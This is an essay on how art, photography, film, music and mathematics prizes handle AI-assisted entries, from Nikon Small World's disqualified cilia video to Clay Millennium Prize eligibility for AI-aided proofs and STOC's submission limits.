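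Xu answered that he had used AI only in post-processing, to make features of his greyscale images easier to see, and that it had not generated the cilia or their movement. Nikon at first agreed, explaining that he had used AI to enhance microscope data, "not for image generation from scratch" (Khedkar, 2026, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*). As criticism continued, Nikon changed the caption to call the video a rendition and began another review. On 9 October, Nikon Small World announced that the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI". It gave first place to a video of a roundworm and a single-celled organism, and said it was not judging Xu's intent or his scientific work.

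The decision was probably right. Hirst could compare the video with two decades of real samples, and enhancement does not normally make cells appear and vanish. But the best evidence would have been the original recording, because anyone could have checked it for the disputed cells. Nikon had the right to request it. The day before the ruling, three weeks after the dispute began, Mill complained that scientists still had not seen it.

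Nikon also did not explain why it changed its mind. It may have learned more about what Xu did, or it may have decided that its rule covers more than images made from scratch. An entrant who wants to use AI to colour a greyscale recording next year needs to know which explanation is right. Nikon has said it will revisit the rules.

### When a picture is evidence

An embellished neon ram doesn't need to be accurate, but Xu's video was presented as showing a sick child's airway and could have given a parent or medical student a false idea of the disease. Mill notes that biologists teach their students to treat microscope images as scientific evidence and to process them openly and faithfully.

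Whether a picture is true is a separate question from who made it. An entrant who painted imaginary cells by hand would deserve more credit as an artist than one who got them from a chatbot, but the video would be just as misleading. AI can also do much of the work on an image without making it false. In the letter, Mill accepts the use of AI to remove noise and reconstruct images, and says it already does much of the hard work in the field. Even artificial colour need not mislead anyone if the caption explains what each colour represents.

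This is a good reason for a scientific contest to adopt strict liability, as anti-doping has, and disqualify a false image whatever the entrant intended. The rule is much less harsh here than in anti-doping, because the entrant loses a prize rather than facing a four-year ban.

Viewers also expect a documentary photograph to show a scene that really happened. In July 2026 a city contest in Hohhot, China, revoked first prize for a picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench, after a viewer noticed garbled writing on their vests. The organiser said the picture was AI-generated and not an original photograph of a real scene, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). A composite of three workers from three real photographs, made without AI, would also have shown a scene that never happened.

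Viewers can also be wrong about what is real. Many claimed that a prize-winning photograph of an owl under a red and green sky was AI-generated, and one photographer doubted that Oklahoma could have had red auroras that night. PetaPixel's *AI or a Composite?* (2026) reports that there had been a strong geomagnetic storm, which can cause auroras. The storm makes the sky more plausible but doesn't show whether the owl was in front of it.

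### The Oscars and the Grammys

Films and recordings combine many people's work, so their awards can set different limits for different roles. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said in 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. It told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. Its rules for the 2027 ceremony are stricter about acting and writing. Only humans can receive acting nominations, for performances they gave and consented to, and screenplays must have human authors.

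The Academy largely leaves its voters to judge the rest of a partly AI-made film. It can ask for details of AI use and human authorship if a question arises, but it does not require every film to declare its AI use. This is a weakness, because voters cannot weigh human authorship properly unless they know what the AI did.

The acting rule also leaves open how much software may alter a performance. Adrien Brody won best actor in 2025 for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to refine some of the sounds in his Hungarian dialogue. Brody plainly gave the performance, so he would presumably still be eligible under the new rule. It is less clear whether an actor should be eligible if software replaced his whole voice or changed his facial expression in every scene.

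The Recording Academy has had a rule since 2023 that only human creators can win Grammys. A work with no human authorship is ineligible, but one with AI elements can enter if the human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial). That contribution must also be relevant to the category. If a person writes a song and an AI sings it, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not a performance award.

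This is better than a single limit for the whole recording, because eligibility depends on whether a human did the work that the award is for. In 2025 the Beatles won a Grammy for best rock performance with "Now and Then", for which engineers had used AI to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old demo tape. The AI made the recording possible, but Lennon did the singing. Compliance is again hard to prove, because nobody can tell from listening how much of a lyric the credited songwriter wrote. The Recording Academy therefore has to rely heavily on what entrants tell it.

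### Four rules for one heron

Suppose a wildlife contest receives a photograph of a heron standing in a lake at dusk. It measures 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, or 24 million in all. The photographer has used AI to remove noise, which changes nearly every pixel slightly, and generative fill to put a fish in the heron's beak. The fish covers 300 by 200 pixels:

60,000 ÷ 24,000,000 = 0.25% of the picture

The contest is meant to show what real animals did, so it should accept the noise reduction and reject the fish. The table shows how four possible rules would treat each of these edits, a fish pasted in by hand, and a picture made entirely by AI.

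| Version of the picture | No AI tools | AI may change up to 10% of pixels | AI may correct but not add | AI entries in their own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes noise | Out (wrong) | Out (wrong) | In | AI class (wrong) |
| AI adds the fish | Out | In (wrong) | Out | AI class |
| Photographer pastes in a fish from another photo | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | In (wrong) | Main class (wrong) |
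| AI makes the whole picture | Out | Out | Out | AI class |

A ban on AI tools is easy to state, but it disqualifies harmless corrections and misses fakery done without AI. It is also getting harder to follow, because ordinary editing programs now contain AI. Compton's *Fairgoers accuse some winning Kentucky State Fair photography entries of using AI* reports that when fairgoers questioned winning pictures in 2026, one entrant replied that she had used Photoshop and Lightroom. Both programs offer generative tools, so her answer does little to show whether she used AI.

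Limiting the share of the picture that AI may change gives the worst results of the four, though it sounds more precise. The number of altered pixels is a poor measure here of how much the picture's content has changed, because the fish matters far more than the noise. A limit high enough to allow noise reduction would allow nearly everything else. A share limit makes more sense for a work like a screenplay, where the share of pages AI wrote is at least a rough measure of its share of the work.

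A rule based on the role AI played comes closest to the contest's aim, but it is hard to word. The Nikon Photo Contest, which is separate from Small World, bans AI-generated images but lets entrants edit their own pictures with AI. An entrant could call adding the fish "editing". "Correct but not add" is stricter, but it leaves unclear whether entrants may use a program that sharpens blurred feathers by drawing in detail the camera never recorded. That might be acceptable in a print for the living room but not in a picture used to identify a species. Nikon faced much the same question over Xu's cells.

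The role rule also does not cover the pasted fish, because it applies only to AI. A wildlife contest could fix this by forbidding entrants to add any animal or object that was not in the scene, whatever tool they use. An art contest should not copy that rule, because it would forbid the embellishment that Neon Lights invited. It could instead require entrants to start from their own photograph, but an entrant could then turn a photograph of a thumb into a picture of a ram. The contest would therefore also need to specify how much of the original must remain.

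Requiring entrants to disclose AI use and judging those works in a separate class avoids some of these arguments. After Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture made using the image generator Midjourney, the fair required artists to declare any AI use. In 2023, 19 of the 55 digital entries had used AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*. That is enough for a separate class, but entrants should also have to say what the AI changed, because a bare declaration would put the noise-reduced heron photo alongside pictures made without a camera.

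alexkess, in *The Week Photography Contests Lost the Plot*, proposes five classes: straight capture, edited capture, composite or digitally enhanced, AI-assisted and AI-generated. This treats the edits more fairly, but it replaces one disputed boundary with four, and a county show might get only two or three entries in each class. Organisers would have to police the AI class too. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray won an award for AI images with a real photograph of a flamingo, as Astray (2024), in *I won an AI image award with a real photo*, explained.

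All four rules depend on knowing what the entrant did. The same proposal would have finalists submit raw files, the unprocessed data from a camera's sensor. An examiner who compared the heron's raw file with the finished picture would see that the fish was missing from the raw file. Raw files are weaker evidence that a scene was real, because someone can photograph an AI image on a good screen and get a genuine raw file. Many phones save raw files only if the owner changes a setting, so contests need to ask for them well before the deadline.

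Organisers do better to check finalists privately before publishing their names, as with a literary longlist. Hasselblad, a Swedish camera maker, published 70 finalists for its 2026 Masters competition, and online commenters quickly flagged a street photograph as suspicious. The company reviewed it and disqualified the photographer, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated ‘Photo’ Disqualified From Hasselblad Masters 2026* (2026). Hasselblad did not have to withdraw a prize, but the accusation was already public.

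## The Millennium Prizes: who wins when an AI system finds the proof

The Mathematical Olympiad sets problems that its organisers have already solved, so a proof matters only as evidence of what the contestant can do. A proof that settles an open problem is valuable whoever finds it. Bernard Suits's reason for forbidding efficient methods does not apply to open problems, because nobody made them difficult for the sake of a game. Excluding machines is therefore harder to justify, but it is also harder to decide who deserves the credit. A proof may depend on earlier mathematicians' ideas, on the person who directed the AI, and on the company that built it and paid for the computing.

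In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. It has awarded one prize, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, and he declined it. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems helped settle two more of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

### What Clay requires

Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, adopted in 2018, sets four conditions for a prize:

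1. A qualifying outlet, normally a respected refereed journal, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. It answers the questions in the problem's official description.

Clay alone judges whether a solution meets the last two requirements. If it decides to examine a solution closely, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. Nobody can apply for the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* bar direct submissions.

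Clay may give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or award nothing, for instance if it cannot decide who deserves the credit. It gives "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights others published earlier, and it may include those people in the award.

The Millennium Prize rules don't limit the use of aids or mention AI. A mathematician who gets help from a chatbot breaks no rule, but the rules also don't specify how much of the work someone must do to count as a solver.

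### A force in the fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Setting *ν* to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. A solver can settle it by proving any one of four statements:

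| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches thin. It is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and calculate the force it would need, but that force will usually become infinite as well. OpenAI's system found a flow in which the growing terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

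OpenAI had started a week earlier, on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, giving A and B to some groups and C and D to others. About 100 agents first found a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force, in around 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used its Codex software to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and have a computer check it. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

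Some specialists may still feel that OpenAI found a loophole. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts write the problem without the force, and that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to that case. They might care because, as the table shows, A and C could both be true, so a fluid without the force might always flow smoothly even if C is proved.

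The prize, though, depends on the official problem description, which allows a smooth force. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote it, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Clay chose the wording 26 years ago, and it would be unfair to tighten it after someone had met its terms.

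OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* infers that the company doubted whether a proof with a force meets Clay's criteria. The inference is weak because OpenAI states that it has resolved the prize problem. The company had also spent more than the prize is worth, and claiming the money would have inflamed an existing dispute over credit. OpenAI's statement has limited formal effect because Clay takes no applications, but the company could probably keep its proof out of contention by never submitting it to a journal.

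### Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. For about a year they had used AI models from both companies to extend a method by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth. On 15 August 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge made it work with a smooth force. They published shortly before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI.

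Buckmaster had spoken to OpenAI by phone the day before. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

In a post covered by TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. They were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. Buckmaster says he declined OpenAI's offers.

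The two accounts of authorship conflict less than the headlines suggested, because both men may have been talking about the paper on OpenAI's proof. They also disagree about how much people contributed to that proof. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had worked "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI itself describes its staff choosing problems, moving agents and passing on results. Bubeck answers that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both could be right. Directing 10,000 agents is real work, but it resembles running a department, and mathematicians don't normally credit a department's theorem to its head.

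The more serious question is whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work, since they had been putting their drafts into Codex. OpenAI said on 8 September that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. This denial is firmer but narrower, because it covers the period of the August breakthrough and leaves out the earlier months of the project and anything Alpöge typed.

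Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI had solved the forced version of the problem, which hardly anyone else was attempting. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI gave its agents all four statements and a stored copy of the internet that included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI also admits that the rumour of a solution prompted its attempt, and such a rumour is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on a famous problem.

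TNW lists facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence already asks companies for a confidential log before giving an award. Clay could reasonably do the same, since a Lean proof shows that a theorem is true but not where the ideas came from.

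All sides agree that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve a large share of the credit. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa should get a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society also worried that other researchers cannot use the model that found the proof.

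On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined Clay giving the prize to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa because it cannot give it to an AI. The rule on earlier insights allows such people to be included in an award, which fits awkwardly if there is no other winner. But Clay interprets its own rules, and it would be sensible to read this one as allowing the award. A million dollars is no incentive to a company that spends several million on one attempt, but it might encourage a mathematician to publish a promising method early if she knew she could share the prize when an AI completed the proof.

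### Seventeen million lines of proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Like OpenAI, he used a model that was not available to the public. He released the proof in Lean, and it also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement.

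It is easier to credit a human here than in the Navier–Stokes case. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting where he might be able to combine two ideas, and that Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Alpöge has interests on both sides, since a larger role for Claude is good publicity for his employer and a larger role for himself strengthens his claim to the prize.

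The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, endorsed the proof the next day. But nobody has yet explained it in a form mathematicians can read. The code runs to 17 million lines, and Alpöge's attempt to turn it into prose passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A referee reading 50 pages every day would need more than 13 years to finish it.

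Alpöge put the proof on his personal website, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). A personal website would not normally count as a qualifying outlet, so Clay's two-year wait has probably not begun. Clay can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. A Lean check is better evidence of correctness than most referees can give, provided people confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

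Correctness may not be enough to win the prize, however. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said the path to rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It said the institute's rules are based on correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On that view, the prize could be delayed for many years even if nobody doubts the proof.

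Clay has a good reason to want a proof that people can understand, since it set the problems partly to deepen human understanding, and the same standard would apply to an unreadable proof by a person. But its written condition is only that the proof be generally accepted. The evidence it may consider includes articles, conferences and other awards, and experts could produce plenty of all three about a proof they trust but don't understand.

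If the prize is meant to reward understanding, the people who make the proof readable will have done much of what Clay wants. Clay's rules let it reward insights that came before a solution but have no similar provision for later explanations. Other mathematicians spent years writing out Perelman's argument in full, yet Clay offered the prize to him alone. That was fair because Perelman had supplied the ideas himself, but leaving out the people who explain a proof is harder to defend when a machine supplied some of the ideas and people have to work out what they mean.

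### Whether the winner must be a person

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay for a proof found with AI. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing. Earlier, in September, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had described that problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried".

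Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible except Clay's directors, its scientific advisers and certain people connected with it. An AI system could not receive the prize because it is not a legal person and cannot own money. A company perhaps could, since lawyers often use "person" to include companies, and the tax provision that Clay cites to define disqualified persons covers some corporations. The mention of heirs suggests that the rules were written with human winners in mind, but it doesn't exclude others. Alpöge's eligibility depends on whether Clay regards him as a solver.

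Clay could accept a proof as a solution, name the AI system in the citation and still give the money only to people. Clay would then not have to treat a solved problem as open just because an AI system solved it. If no human contributed enough to deserve a share, Clay could keep the money.

Other prize-givers would learn a lot from Clay's reasons, but they may never see them. Clay keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them, and it doesn't have to explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates. Secrecy helps referees speak frankly about colleagues. Clay could still publish a page on how it treats AI without revealing what any referee said, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport publishes its reasoning on running blades.

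### Judging researchers by their results

Clay can wait years before judging one proof, but conferences and hiring committees have to judge many papers within months. A paper adds to knowledge, and it also serves as an informal credential because universities treat it as evidence of the author's ability when hiring. AI help does not reduce a paper's contribution to knowledge if the result is correct, but it can make the paper nearly worthless as a credential.

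The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting to deal with this. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

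Allowing AI makes sense for a conference that wants good theorems. Like an oral examination, the video tests whether at least one author understands the paper, but the test is fairly weak. An author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, nobody interrupts with questions, and the other authors need not appear. Making submissions public may be more effective, since few researchers want colleagues to see that they don't understand their own paper.

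The limit of five has not kept submissions down. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. A cap stops one person from sending in 50 papers, but it doesn't affect the many researchers who used to send in one and can now write three.

A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar for hiring, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They urge committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 on, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The limit removes most of the reward for producing papers in bulk. A hiring committee can also ask follow-up questions, which makes its test much better than a recorded video.

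The cut-off date is harder on newcomers. A researcher who finished a doctorate in 2020 can show three recent papers and everything from before July 2026, while a student who began publishing that autumn can show only three papers. Committees could reduce this disadvantage by giving more weight to the interview, where both candidates have to explain a proof at the board.
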